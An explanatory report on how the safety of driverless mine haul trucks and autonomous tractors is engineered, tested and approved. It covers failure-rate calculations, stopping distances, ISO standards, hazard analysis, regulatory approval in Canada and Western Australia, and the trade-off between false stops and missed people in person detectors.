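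BSI (2023), Britain's standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that stops a safety function from working when needed or makes it less likely to work. A mine truck that brakes for no reason has not failed dangerously in this sense, though it may disrupt work. A dangerous failure does not always cause an accident, because the brakes may fail while the road is empty and somebody may find the fault before anyone is hurt.

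The levels apply to a single machine, so a large fleet can have more failures than they suggest. If each of the 420 trucks at the Baishihu mine ran for 6,000 hours a year and only just met level d, this one function would fail dangerously about two and a half times a year on average across the fleet.

### Building a stop that reaches level d

The requirement covers what the truck must do and how reliably it must do it. Most of the figures in this example are invented. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 11 metres in the second it takes to detect somebody and apply the brakes. If it then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs another 41 metres to stop, or 52 in total. If a wet road halves its braking, the total becomes 93 metres.

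An engineer could therefore write: "When fully loaded, on the steepest wet descent, at up to 40 km/h, the truck shall detect a person 100 metres ahead, start braking within one second and stop before reaching them. The function shall meet level d. If the truck detects a fault in the function, it shall stop and stay stopped." A test team can check the distance on a road, but the failure rate that level d allows is far too low to measure that way, so the engineer has to calculate it from the parts.

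The simplest design has one sensor, one controller and one brake. Suppose the sensor fails dangerously twice in a million hours, and the controller and brake once each. All three have to work, so their rates add up to four dangerous failures per million hours. That rate falls in level b, but the requirement is fewer than one per million hours.

Self-diagnosis is usually the cheapest improvement. If continuous self-checks catch 90% of dangerous faults in the sensor and controller, the truck can stop before it next needs to detect someone. The combined rate of undetected dangerous faults in those two parts falls from 3 to 0.3 per million hours. Diagnosis helps much less with the brake, because the truck still cannot stop after detecting that its only brake has failed. With brake failures included, the total is 1.3 per million hours, which is level c.

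The truck therefore needs a second brake. If the brakes fail independently and the mine tests both every 1,000 hours, both will be out of action together about 0.001 times per million hours. This is roughly one brake's failure rate squared, times the hours between tests. But some causes, such as contaminated fluid in a shared hydraulic line, disable both brakes at once. If 5% of brake failures have a common cause, those failures add 0.05 per million hours, fifty times as much as independent failures do. The total is now about 0.35 per million hours, comfortably within level d.

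| Design | Dangerous failures per million hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one controller, one brake | 4 | b |
| With self-diagnosis in the sensor and controller | 1.3 | c |
| With a second brake as well | 0.35 | d |
| With a second sensor and controller as well | 0.07 | e |
| The same, but 20% of sensor and controller failures have a common cause | 0.11 | d |

The last two rows show how much depends on the assumed share of failures that two sensors have in common, which is hard to measure for new sensors. ISO 13849 deals with this through a checklist that awards points for measures such as separating the cables and using different technologies. A design needs 65 points out of 100. The checklist encourages good practice, but a passing score is weak evidence for the assumed share, which can determine whether the truck reaches level e.

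ISO 13849 also sorts designs into five categories by how their parts are arranged, from a single channel with no testing to redundant channels that keep working even as faults accumulate. Its simpler methods suit matched channels better than unequal ones, such as a laser scanner paired with a radar. In 2026 ISO published a technical report on calculating failure rates for unequal pairs. The hardware part of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* adds requirements for hydraulic brakes and steering at level d, and covers systems that must keep operating after a fault, such as steering. A truck that loses steering while slowing down on a bend may leave the road before it stops.

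### When nothing has broken

The figure of 0.35 failures per million hours covers only hardware that breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out, but it can fail because of how it was designed. If the braking software is designed for more grip than wet roads provide, the fault appears across the fleet whenever the road is wet enough. Engineers call this a systematic failure. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, states that such failures "cannot usually be quantified". It lists design mistakes, overlooked environmental conditions and poor operator interfaces among the causes.

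Standards therefore control systematic failures mainly by requiring a development process with specifications, reviews and tests, and the measures are stricter at higher levels. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, note that safety standards have no measure of how effective these steps are. Even if a manufacturer can show that it followed the process for level d, it cannot show that its software causes fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

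The software can also mistake a crouching person for a rock even when the camera and processor are working correctly. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, treats this as a limit of the intended function. The standard covers functions that cannot perceive a situation, cope badly with changes in sensor input or surroundings, or make unexpected decisions. For the haul truck, this means replacing "a person" in the requirement with "a person who is standing, crouching, lying down, partly hidden by a berm, or covered in the same dust as the road."

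*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes an empty driverless truck that lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved ramp, probably because somebody had overwatered the ramp. The truck braked, slid out of its lane and stopped against the roadside earth bank. Engineers who analysed its data concluded that it had "operated as designed". The truck needed a lower speed on wet ramps or a better response to a skid. More reliable brakes would not have helped, because the brakes came on.

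### Can a learned detector reach level d?

Machine learning makes this problem harder because the software learns to tell people from rocks from examples, rather than following a rule that someone wrote. Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of learned classifiers between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and compare this with the strictest level in IEC 61508, which allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. No truck needs that level under ISO 19014, so their comparison exaggerates the gap for mining.

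Even if the detector misses only 1 person in 1,000, the best rate in that range, a truck with a person in its path once every 100 hours would fail to stop ten times in a million hours. That is nearly 30 times as often as in the hardware calculation. In practice, the detector gets many images of the same person as the truck approaches, so the truck may still stop if the detector misses them in one image. But someone who is crouching in one image is probably still crouching in the next, and the detector may miss them each time.

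Following a prescribed process is also less convincing here, because the measures in IEC 61508 were designed for software that people write line by line. Adler and Klaes instead propose an explicit safety argument that includes its assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote templates for such arguments. For example, if the truck detects workers with an infrared camera, the argument has to include the assumption that their body heat shows through their clothes. The mine may then need a rule about what people wear on the haul road.

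Guidance has advanced since 2022. In 2024 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. Neither sets performance levels for learned detectors on haul trucks or tractors. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's 2020 guideline on functional safety explicitly excludes perception systems and AI. In a 2021 white paper, the group accepted that functional safety was not enough for machine learning and recommended a broader safety case.

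A manufacturer can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping the learned software out of the safety function. A laser scanner with fixed rules can stop the truck for any object above a certain size, however the learned detector classifies it. But the truck will also stop unnecessarily, because a scanner set to detect a crouching person will also detect a rock of the same size. These stops may be acceptable on a well-kept mine road but not in a field of tall crops, which is one reason detection tests matter so much for driverless tractors.

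### The driver of the water cart

The strongest criticism of functional safety in mining is that it covers the safety-related parts of the control system but neglects the role people play in the whole operation. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, written for the US government's workplace safety research institute, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) drew this conclusion from visits to ten mines in four countries and a review of the standards. IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety system but does not cover human-factor requirements in detail. It calls for clear displays but gives no method for evaluating them.

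ISO 19014 goes further in excluding safeguards that rely on people to respond. A warning light cannot have a performance level, because it does not control the machine. The standard's hardware part does not cover cameras and radars that inform people but do not affect the machine's movement. This probably excludes the screen in the water cart that shows its driver where the driverless trucks are going.

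The standard has a good reason not to grade warnings: if a buzzer could earn level d, a manufacturer might fit one instead of a better brake. The standard also takes some account of human behaviour, since anyone scoring controllability must consider whether an operator might panic or press the same button repeatedly. But it does not require anyone on the scoring team to know about human factors, and because it excludes the screen, it does not require that drivers be able to read the screen at a glance. This gap matters because the most common incidents in the Western Australian summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues studied involved human-driven vehicles entering a driverless truck's path. ISO 21448 does better because it includes confusion, overload and inattention among the possible causes of harm.

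System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that includes people from the start. A white paper from equipment makers and mining companies recommended it in 2020, alongside conventional methods, because complex systems can cause harm even when no component has failed. The team first defines the accidents it wants to prevent. It then diagrams the operation as controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each gives and the information each receives. For every command, it considers what would happen if the command were missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe command could arise and writes a requirement to prevent it.

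The collision between the haul truck and the water cart shows what STPA can add. The control system had released a new turning loop, creating an unmarked "virtual intersection" that nobody had explained to people on the site. The cart had a screen, but its driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. A calculation of brake failures would not reveal this problem. An STPA team would examine the command to release the loop and notice that someone could give it too early. They would then require the control system to keep a new road closed until a named person confirms that the markings are in place, which an engineer can test in an afternoon.

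Finding the right command is harder before an accident than after it, because the team has to pick it out from hundreds of others and may draw the diagram without the person who waters the roads. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend using systems-based methods alongside conventional ones, but they list assessing the systems-based methods among the research still needed. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a manufacturer cannot use it to show that the truck meets level d or to work out whether a second sensor is worth its cost.

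## How is a driverless mine truck accepted for work?

Whether a driverless truck can safely share a road with a water cart depends partly on the mine's roads, its radio network, the equipment in the cart and the people who let the cart in. A mine therefore has to accept the whole system for work, not just the truck.

### Keeping the truck and the cart apart

Most commercial haulage systems use the same set of protections, and the cart's driver meets nearly all of them on the way into the pit. Driverless trucks work inside an autonomous operating zone, and the driver needs permission to cross its boundary. The cart must carry the right equipment or follow an escort vehicle that does. In Western Australia's code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum advises mine designers to plan the entry points, signs and perimeter early. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles so that fewer of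 them need to enter the zone.

Inside the zone, the cart and every truck report their positions by radio. The control system reserves a stretch of road ahead of each truck, and the truck may drive only on that stretch. As the truck moves forward, the system releases the road behind it and reserves more in front, unless that road is already reserved for another truck or the cart is on it. If the system reserves no more road, the truck slows and stops at the end of its stretch.

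Position reports don't cover boulders, or a fitter who has climbed down from a broken-down vehicle. Each truck therefore also carries sensors to detect obstacles, and it brakes for anything large enough in its path, whether or not the control system has a record of it.

If a truck loses radio contact, its information about the cart goes out of date, so the truck stops. The designer has to choose how long it waits before stopping. At 40 km/h, a truck that waits two seconds travels 22 metres on old information before it starts to respond. A shorter wait causes more needless stops, for example when a truck passes from one radio mast to the next. The department lists the time a truck takes to switch masts, along with delay and lost data, among the things to consider when designing the network.

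Needless stops also carry risk, because someone may have to enter the zone to inspect the stopped truck. The department lists that visit as a hazard.

Stopping the truck when the radio link goes silent also does not protect against a false message. If a fault or an intruder makes the cart appear 200 metres from its true position, the link still seems to be working and the truck keeps driving until its own sensors detect the cart. A talk published by the Holmes Safety Association (2022), a mine safety organisation, described driverless haulage as totally reliant on wireless technology and warned that the relevant safety standards barely considered cybersecurity.

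The department's incident-reporting rules under the 1994 Act show that it worried about trucks moving when they should be stopped. Mines had to report a truck that failed to stop on command or started moving without an all-clear, but not one that failed to start.

### Forty-two metres or seventy-three

The system must reserve at least as much road as the truck needs to stop, and the sensors must detect a stationary cart from at least that far away. The distance is:

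d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the truck's speed, t is the time it takes to detect the cart and apply the brakes, and a is how quickly it then slows down. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes take effect, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

A truck travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) that takes one second to respond covers 11 metres before it starts braking. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²), it needs another 31 metres to stop, for a total of 42. On a slippery road where it can slow by only 1 m/s², braking takes 62 metres and the total is 73. The brake engineer's 52 metres came from the same calculation, with braking of 1.5 m/s².

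| Speed | Stopping distance at 2 m/s² | Stopping distance at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 13 m | 21 m |
| 30 km/h | 26 m | 43 m |
| 40 km/h | 42 m | 73 m |
| 50 km/h | 62 m | 110 m |
| 60 km/h | 86 m | 156 m |

Suppose the truck's sensors reliably detect a cart at 60 metres. That is enough at 40 km/h on the dry road but 13 metres too short on the slippery one. The mine can ask for longer-range sensors or slow the truck down. Solving the equation for speed gives a limit of 49 km/h on the dry road and 36 km/h on the slippery one. Neither limit includes a margin for error.

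If dust cuts the detection range to 40 metres, the speed limit on the dry road falls to 39 km/h. Watering the road restores the range but may reduce grip, and with these figures the watered road has the lower limit. A mine that waters its roads to help the sensors therefore has to check how the water affects braking.

All these distances assume a level road. On a ramp that drops one metre in every ten, a common gradient in open pits, gravity cancels almost 1 m/s² of braking. The truck that stopped in 42 metres on the flat needs about 71 metres on this ramp. A truck that could brake at only 1 m/s² on the flat can barely slow down here, and no realistic speed limit will make up for that, so the mine has to keep trucks off the ramp until it dries.

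A wet-weather rule therefore has to state who declares the road wet, what speed then applies, which ramps close and who reopens them, because the truck may not detect that the road is slippery until it brakes. On a wet road, the control system also has to reserve more road ahead of each truck. The department counts stopping work in bad weather among its primary controls, ahead of measures that only limit the damage after something goes wrong.

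The equation also treats the cart as stationary. If the cart is approaching at 40 km/h and its driver doesn't brake, it covers 73 metres in the 6.6 seconds that the truck takes to stop on the dry road. The sensors would have to detect the cart 115 metres away for the truck to stop just as the cart reached it. On the slippery road, they would have to detect it more than 200 metres away. Much of the design effort in these systems goes into preventing such encounters because obstacle detection is a poor substitute for traffic control.

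### What ISO 17757 covers

ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is the international standard for autonomous machines in mines and earth-moving. It sets safety requirements for the machines and for the hardware, software and infrastructure that support them, on the surface and underground. It also gives guidance on safe use over the life of the system. Other standards cover remote control and the hazards of ordinary dump trucks.

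A shared standard is useful because mines buy from many suppliers, so a truck from one company has to share the road with a cart from another. In International Mining's *ISO discusses its new standard for autonomy in mining*, Dan Roley, a former chair of the ISO committee responsible for the standard, explains that machines designed and built in different countries have to work together safely.

ISO published the first edition in 2017 and the second in 2019. It reviewed the second in 2024 and confirmed it unchanged, so the text is older than most of the trucks now at work. No revision appears to be under way, as the working group's entry on iTeh Standards, *ISO/TC 127/SC 2/WG 22*, lists only the two published editions.

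Two new, separate ISO standards would together address two of the weaknesses of functional safety, but neither is finished. ISO 6135 would apply the ISO 21448 approach for road vehicles to earth-moving machines. In that approach, engineers look for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. ISO intends the standard to cover design, testing and use, but the draft excludes machines that go on learning after development. Its committee ballot opened on 19 May 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. ISO 25366, which is at an earlier stage, would use human-factors techniques to verify control systems that replace or assist an operator. ISO links the two drafts, so these techniques would apply to systems developed under ISO 6135.

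### Trying the truck out on site

A manufacturer can build a truck to ISO 17757 without knowing whether the radio signal reaches the bottom of a particular pit. The mine and its supplier find that out during commissioning.

Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum code, the two companies first agree in writing who is responsible for what and assign each task to a competent person. They then choose and survey a test area, which is away from the rest of the mine because the tests are dangerous. For example, testing whether a truck stops for a water cart requires sending it towards an object of that size. The department asks the team to identify the hazards of this phase separately, and gives safety-critical tests as an example.

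The test plan covers three areas, which for the haul truck might look like this:

- In the safety-system tests, the team cuts the radio link or puts a target in the road and measures where the truck stops.
- In the operational tests, the loaded truck has to keep to its lane on the tightest bend.
- In the integration tests, the cart drives onto a reserved stretch of road, and the team checks that the control system takes the reservation back and the truck responds.

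Each test result should be traceable to the version of the system that was tested. If a truck passes every braking test on version 7 of its software, and the supplier then installs version 8 before handover to correct a display fault, someone has to decide which tests to repeat. People may overlook that decision if the test sheets don't record the software version.

The department also wants a formal process for defects still unresolved when testing ends, but it doesn't specify which defects should keep the truck from starting work. A mine might accept a truck that stops for blowing dust for a few months, with a rule for windy days. It shouldn't accept a truck that fails to detect a low trailer unless it can keep every such trailer out of the zone. The mine should decide which defects would rule a truck out before testing, when nobody yet knows which ones will be expensive to fix.

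The department expects the test plan to follow the supplier's recommended procedures and the mine to base its acceptance on the supplier's specifications, which gives the supplier a great deal of influence over the outcome. This is reasonable up to a point, because the supplier knows the system best. But a general procedure won't cover a local condition, such as clay on one ramp, unless the mine adds it. The code sets no minimum number of test runs and no stopping distances, so two mines could both follow it closely and accept trucks of quite different quality.

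Handover comes after the companies have the necessary approvals and the staff have passed their competency assessments. The process can be slow. ASI Mining, which supplied the system for the converted trucks at Roy Hill, tested it there for nearly two years before declaring it ready for other fleets, according to CIM Magazine's *A triumph for agnostic autonomous haulage* (2023).

The department recommends calibrating and testing a truck again after repairs, after a component upgrade, and when it returns to driverless work. The Ministry of Mining and Critical Minerals' *Health, Safety and Reclamation Code for Mines in British Columbia* (2026) replaces the check that a driver makes before setting off. It requires a qualified person to examine an autonomous truck and read its logbook whenever the truck is serviced, and at least every 24 operating hours.

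### Stopping the cart as well

Commissioning concentrates on the truck, but the most common incidents in Western Australia's published summaries began when a person drove into a truck's path. A collision-prevention system on the person's vehicle could help in these cases by warning the driver of an imminent collision and, if necessary, applying the brakes or stopping the engine from driving the wheels.

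Komatsu's South African company obtained a certificate for collision warning and avoidance systems in 2026. Rollins, citing International Mining, writes that the University of Pretoria tested them at the Gerotek vehicle testing ground and then under controlled conditions at a customer's mine. The tests followed a framework from the Minerals Council South Africa, the industry's association, and verified compliance with ISO 21815, the standard for such systems on earth-moving machines. Komatsu was the first maker of surface mining equipment to meet the standard through this independent testing.

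ISO 21815 covers the zones in which the system must detect an object, the levels of collision risk, the warnings and the stopping performance. According to Rollins, the stopping calculation must account for speed, braking capability and system delays, the same quantities as in the equation for the truck. The system must also notify its users when it is unavailable. Otherwise, a driver who has come to rely on it might take less care while it isn't working.

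The university's involvement makes this stronger evidence than a test a supplier designs and runs for its own customer. But the certificate is for Technology Readiness Level 4 on the usual nine-level scale, which means validation under controlled conditions, well short of proof in everyday use. Rollins presents certification as a bridge to approval for whole fleets, which seems optimistic at this level. A mine can conclude that the system works on a test track and in a controlled part of one mine, but not how often it will miss a truck at night in heavy dust.

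The result also does not carry over automatically to other vehicles. Rollins points out that differences in brakes, payload and maintenance make retrofitted machines harder to certify. A water cart gets lighter as it sprays the road, so a system that predicts its stopping distance has to allow for the change.

### Who has to approve it?

British Columbia has the clearest procedure. It first required a plan for autonomous mining in 2022, according to the provincial government's *Historical Health, Safety and Reclamation Codes*, and in 2024 extended the requirement to other new technologies, such as battery vehicles. The province revised its mining code again in June 2026, but none of the six changes listed on its *Health, Safety and Reclamation Code for Mines in British Columbia* page concerns autonomous machines.

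Before using driverless trucks in British Columbia, a mine's manager must send the chief inspector of mines a plan written by a qualified professional. The chief inspector must confirm that the plan meets the code and suits the site. The plan must include a detailed risk assessment, the system's limitations and back-ups, a training programme and an account of how people and human-driven vehicles will interact with the machines. The mine's health and safety committee must have a chance to comment first. *Emerging Technology Implementation* (Government of British Columbia, 2024) explains that this doesn't mean the committee endorses the technology.

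The inspector also receives a commissioning plan, but the list of required contents does not include the results of the commissioning tests. The province does not expect companies to disclose proprietary details of components either. So the chief inspector mostly judges whether the mine has a sound method for finding out if the trucks are safe, which the mine must then carry out.

The machine needs separate certification from a body accredited by the Standards Council of Canada. The certifier uses a standard from CSA, the Canadian standards organisation, if one applies. Otherwise it uses one that the Council recognises or, if there is none, one that the chief inspector accepts. The province allows these alternatives so that mines can buy equipment from other countries.

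After approval, the mine must update the plan and wait for new confirmation before making any "material change" to how it uses the technology. The Government of British Columbia counts a change as material if it introduces hazards that the original risk register and list of critical controls don't address. Switching suppliers and letting human-driven vehicles into a zone previously reserved for driverless trucks both count. Adding trucks or enlarging the zone may not count.

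This definition could miss important changes. If a software update lengthens the truck's stopping distance, the hazard is still a collision, which is already on the register. A mine could argue that there is no new hazard, even though the risk has grown. The better reading is that the old controls no longer address the hazard adequately, but the province's examples don't include this case.

Alberta requires employers to meet a standard and get an official's approval. Since 31 March 2023, employers there have had to meet ISO standards for autonomous earth-moving machinery, according to the Government of Alberta's *Change highlights* (2023). That description fits ISO 17757. *Are your mining operations automated?* (Longe, Pacheco and See-Fernandez, 2026) adds that companies also need approval from a provincial director. The Government of Alberta's *Applying for an OHS acceptance or approval*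 (2021) explains that the director can attach legally binding conditions to an approval. It also mentions additional requirements for driverless haulage but doesn't list them, and applicants have to ask the mining inspectors. An outsider can therefore learn much less about the process than in British Columbia. Ontario has no dedicated rules, and Longe and colleagues advise companies there to ask the labour ministry how the province's general safety duties apply.

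In Western Australia, the current legal requirements are harder to determine. In February 2025, the web page for the Department of Mines and Petroleum code still linked the code to the approval of project management plans under the 1994 Act. But ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an entry in a government directory for businesses, places the same code under the 2020 Act and the 2022 mines regulations. Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022) reports that those regulations require the mine operator to have a safety management system in place before mining begins. A company planning a driverless fleet would be wise to ask the regulator whether it also needs a separate plan approved.

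| | British Columbia | Alberta | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before driverless work starts | Chief inspector confirms a detailed plan | Provincial director gives approval | Operator has a safety management system in place; status of the older plan approval unclear |
| Standard for the machine | Certification by an accredited body | ISO standards for autonomous earth-moving machinery | Code suggests relevant standards |
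| Later changes | Material changes wait for confirmation | Director may set binding conditions | Code recommends approval and retesting by the companies |

British Columbia's procedure gives an outsider the best chance of stopping a poor plan, if the outsider understands the technology. Officials get some of that understanding from industry. The governments of British Columbia and Alberta helped prepare the Global Mining Guidelines Group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021) alongside BHP, Rio Tinto, Caterpillar and Komatsu. This gives officials access to people who know the machines, but it may also lead them to see good practice much as the companies do. Like Western Australia's code, British Columbia's rules do not cover remote operations centres, even though a controller's mistake there could affect any truck in the pit.

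No approval of this kind can cover every decision made during a shift. A mine's road map changes constantly, and a new turning loop inside an approved zone would probably count as an ordinary extension of the operating area. A chief inspector might never have reviewed the loop that led to the collision with the water cart. British Columbia covers such decisions with a personal duty. Anyone who enters commands or information that govern how an autonomous truck behaves must do so in a way that keeps its operation safe, much as a driver is responsible for a conventional truck.

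## How is a driverless tractor cleared for an open field?

Most of a mine's protections depend on controlling who enters the pit, which a farm can rarely do. A field may have no gate, a footpath along one side and a house with children nearby, and people who wander in don't carry radios that report their position. Even heavily automated farms tend to have loose perimeters, and workers don't always stay clear of the tractors, according to *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), which introduced a set of orchard images for testing person detectors. A driverless tractor therefore has to detect people itself, or someone has to supervise it closely.

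### The four parts of ISO 18497

ISO 18497 is the international standard for automated farm machinery. In July 2024 ISO replaced the single document of 2018 with four parts:

- Part 1 gives design principles for the whole machine, including how it starts, signals what it is doing, monitors itself and responds to faults.
- Part 2 covers obstacle protection. It deals with "perception" systems, meaning sensors and their software, and "supervisory" systems, which presumably let a person keep watch.
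- Part 3 covers machines that rely on an autonomous operating zone, and in particular how they detect its boundary.
- Part 4 covers verification and validation, which means checking that the machine meets its requirements and that its protective measures reduce the risk as intended.

None of the parts applies to forestry, public roads or machines built before publication.

The manufacturer has considerable influence over when the standard applies. The principles in part 2 cover "significant" hazards of hitting a person or obstacle, and under the final draft from ISO (2024), the manufacturer's risk assessment determines which are significant. This might matter for a light weeding robot, but it hardly matters for a large tractor, which can obviously kill someone.

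Part 3 leaves a larger gap. The 2022 ISO draft excludes the zone itself from its scope, including where the zone is and whether its edge is a fence, a hedge or a line on a map. The standard covers whether the tractor can stay inside the boundary, but not whether the boundary is in the right place. If a farmer draws the boundary on the wrong side of a footpath, a tractor can meet part 3 and still cross the path.

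The committee also decided against using SAE J3016, the scale that most people know from cars. This standard from the vehicle engineers' association SAE has six levels of driving automation, from none at level 0 to a car that can drive itself anywhere at level 5. ISO says farm machines are too varied for such a scale, the same reason it gives for leaving out detailed requirements. For example, a tractor pulling a sprayer and one pulling a disc harrow could have the same level but need different protection, because the sprayer can harm people with drifting chemicals and the harrow with steel blades. The level describes only how much of the driving the machine does, so it doesn't account for how wide the implement is or who might be standing behind it.

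Rejecting the scale was sensible, but manufacturers will have no simple substitute until someone writes the type C standards for particular machines.

### What stands in for a person?

Part 4 lists five ways to verify a protective measure: inspection, measurement, testing, simulation and analysis. A table in ISO's final draft gives the minimum verification for each requirement. Inspection is enough for a warning lamp, while obstacle detection needs a combination of methods. The tests include introducing a fault, such as unplugging a camera to see whether the tractor stops.

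Four annexes help engineers design these tests. Annex A covers the physical properties of objects and people. The draft circulated for comment (ISO, 2023) lists several dozen, including colour, reflectivity, temperature and electrical conductivity. The list is long because each kind of sensor responds to different properties. A mannequin in overalls may look human in an ordinary camera image, but a thermal camera will show an object at the temperature of the field.

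The same draft refers engineers to data on the size of adults and children, including a 2008 Japanese survey and a 1975 American study. It gives a walking speed only for adults, 1.6 metres per second, and that figure comes from industrial settings.

That speed determines how far to the side a tractor has to look. Suppose it travels at 10 km/h, takes one second to respond and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. By the formula used for the haul truck, it stops in 4.7 metres, after 2.4 seconds. An adult walks 3.8 metres in that time, so a tractor pulling an implement 12 metres wide has to watch a strip nearly 20 metres across. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 9.6 metres, which widens the strip to about 31 metres. A strip based only on the draft's adult figure would be too narrow to protect a running child, the person least likely to understand the danger.

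Annex B lists environmental conditions to consider, such as rain, hail, snow, wind, temperature and humidity. Annex C covers test objects. Annex D gives example test procedures and takes up about 25 of the document's 38 pages. All four annexes are "informative", ISO's term for guidance that manufacturers can ignore, so two companies could test with different objects in different weather and both conform to part 4.

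The 2018 edition of the standard had a single test object, which made results easier to compare but was a poor substitute for a person. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture* (2016), written when the edition was still a draft and the object was shaped like a barrel, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues trained a neural network to find the barrel in camera images. When the network reported a barrel, it was right 99.9% of the time in row crops and 90.8% of the time in grass mowing. But it didn't detect people in the same images, so a tractor using it could have stopped for the barrel but not for a person.

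A wider set of test objects makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a company that knows the set can train its detector on it. To prevent such training, a tester can keep some objects, clothes and postures secret until the day of the test.

### 3.6 needless stops a day

A detector can also report an obstacle that isn't there, making the tractor stop needlessly. Suppose a detector examines 10 images a second over a 10-hour day, or 360,000 images. If it raises one false alarm per 100,000 images, the tractor makes an average of 3.6 such stops a day. Even that low error rate may be too high for a farmer who has to check each stop.

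The detector typically scores each image for how likely it is to show a person, and the tractor stops if the score exceeds a threshold. The manufacturer can raise the threshold to reduce false stops, but the detector will then miss more people, since someone half hidden by maize gets a lower score than someone standing on bare soil.

The next table uses invented miss rates to show the effect. It assumes that each stop delays the tractor by 10 minutes, that the tractor works 100 days a year, and that somebody is in its path five times a year.

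| Threshold | False alarms | Needless stops a day | Time lost a day | People missed | Missed people a year, 100 tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 images | 36 | 6 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 1 in 100,000 images | 3.6 | 36 minutes | 1 in 200 | 2.5 |
| High | 1 in a million images | 0.36 | Under 4 minutes | 1 in 50 | 10 |

At the low threshold the tractor is useless because it stands still for most of the day. At the middle threshold it works, but it makes 360 needless stops a year. The high threshold removes 324 of those stops but quadruples the number of missed people. No single farmer is likely to notice the increase. With five encounters with people a year, a tractor would miss one person every 40 years on average at the middle threshold and one every 10 years at the high one. Many of those people would step aside, and nobody would record the miss.

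Nearly all the complaints a manufacturer receives will push it to raise the detection threshold. Only the manufacturer can see the resulting increase in missed detections, and only if it collects data from the whole fleet. The best protection is to set the acceptable miss rate before the complaints start and to repeat the detection tests whenever someone changes the threshold.

False stops also probably make whoever checks them less careful. At the middle threshold, only about 1 stop in 73 is for a real person, so the checker sees about 72 pictures of things like dust and weeds for every picture of a person.

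Engineers can cut false stops without raising the threshold. They can make the tractor stop only after three images in a row show a person. This delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, or about half a metre at 10 km/h, and removes errors that last for a single image. It does little about a dust cloud that looks like a person for two seconds. They can also add a second type of sensor, such as radar, but they then need a rule for combining the two. If either sensor can stop the tractor, it will miss fewer people and stop more often. If both have to agree, the reverse happens.

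False alarms waste less time if the tractor slows down instead of stopping. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), which surveys safety systems for orchard robots, describes an obstacle detection system for autonomous tractors that outputs a safe speed. A tractor that slows to walking pace for a doubtful shape loses a few seconds, and its sensors get a closer view before the system must determine whether to stop.

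### Dust, darkness and tall crops

Published figures on how often a commercial tractor fails to detect people in dust, at night or in tall crops are hard to find. But researchers have published recordings, test procedures and accounts of how detection fails, which show what a convincing test would need.

For *FieldSAFE* (2017), researchers recorded about two hours of grass mowing in a 3.3-hectare Danish field on one October day. They put out rocks, barrels and mannequins of adults and children. In another session, four people walked at random and crossed the tractor's path several times, sometimes sitting or lying down. A drone filmed from above, so anyone testing a detector on the recordings can compare its output with people's actual positions.

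This tests posture reasonably well but weather poorly, because one day in short grass provides little evidence about performance in a dusty field at midnight. The recordings are also too short to measure rare false alarms. At 10 images a second, two hours gives 72,000 images, and the detector in the example raises one false alarm in 100,000 images.

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* provides better evidence on vegetation. Its benchmark has about 76,000 labelled images of people in orchards, many of them partly behind leaves or in unusual postures, and 19,000 images without people. The researchers tested leading pedestrian detectors of the time, which were developed for city streets, and found that their success there did not carry over directly to orchards. Newer detectors are much better, but the finding still counts against a manufacturer that offers road results as evidence about orchards.

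Better software cannot detect a person who is missing from the sensor data. The kiwifruit survey reports that systems using cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can fail to detect partly hidden objects. One autonomous tractor had blind spots beneath its forward sensors and along its sides and rear. Another system treated any point far enough above the points around it as an obstacle. This works on flat ground, but in a tall crop the plants also rise above the ground, and a crouching person may be no taller than the plants.

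The risk can also be highest at one point in the job. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) examines a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, which can injure people. Earlier analysis had found the greatest risk when the robot moves from one row to the next and has not detected someone approaching from the side. The 2025 paper models the chance that the robot fails to detect the person until it is too late to act. A test with people standing in front of the robot halfway down a row would miss this case.

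Britain's Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) has written a procedure that would catch more of these problems. Under its *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), testers record whether the machine detected the target in each trial, along with the distance, angle, lighting and how much of the target was hidden. They then report detection rates for each scenario as well as overall. Suppose a tractor detects all 90 people in daylight trials but only 5 of 10 people standing in maize at dusk. The overall rate of 95% would hide the 50% rate in the harder conditions.

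A companion document, ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), covers what happens after detection. Testers record how much clearance remains when the machine stops and compare video with the sensor logs. The comparison can show whether the machine stopped because it detected the mannequin or the stand holding it up.

Even a careful test day can miss unusual weather, so engineers have built a moving test stand on a farm to expose commercial sensors to outdoor conditions around the clock, all year. This is a good way to find out which conditions blind a sensor, but it doesn't test the whole tractor.

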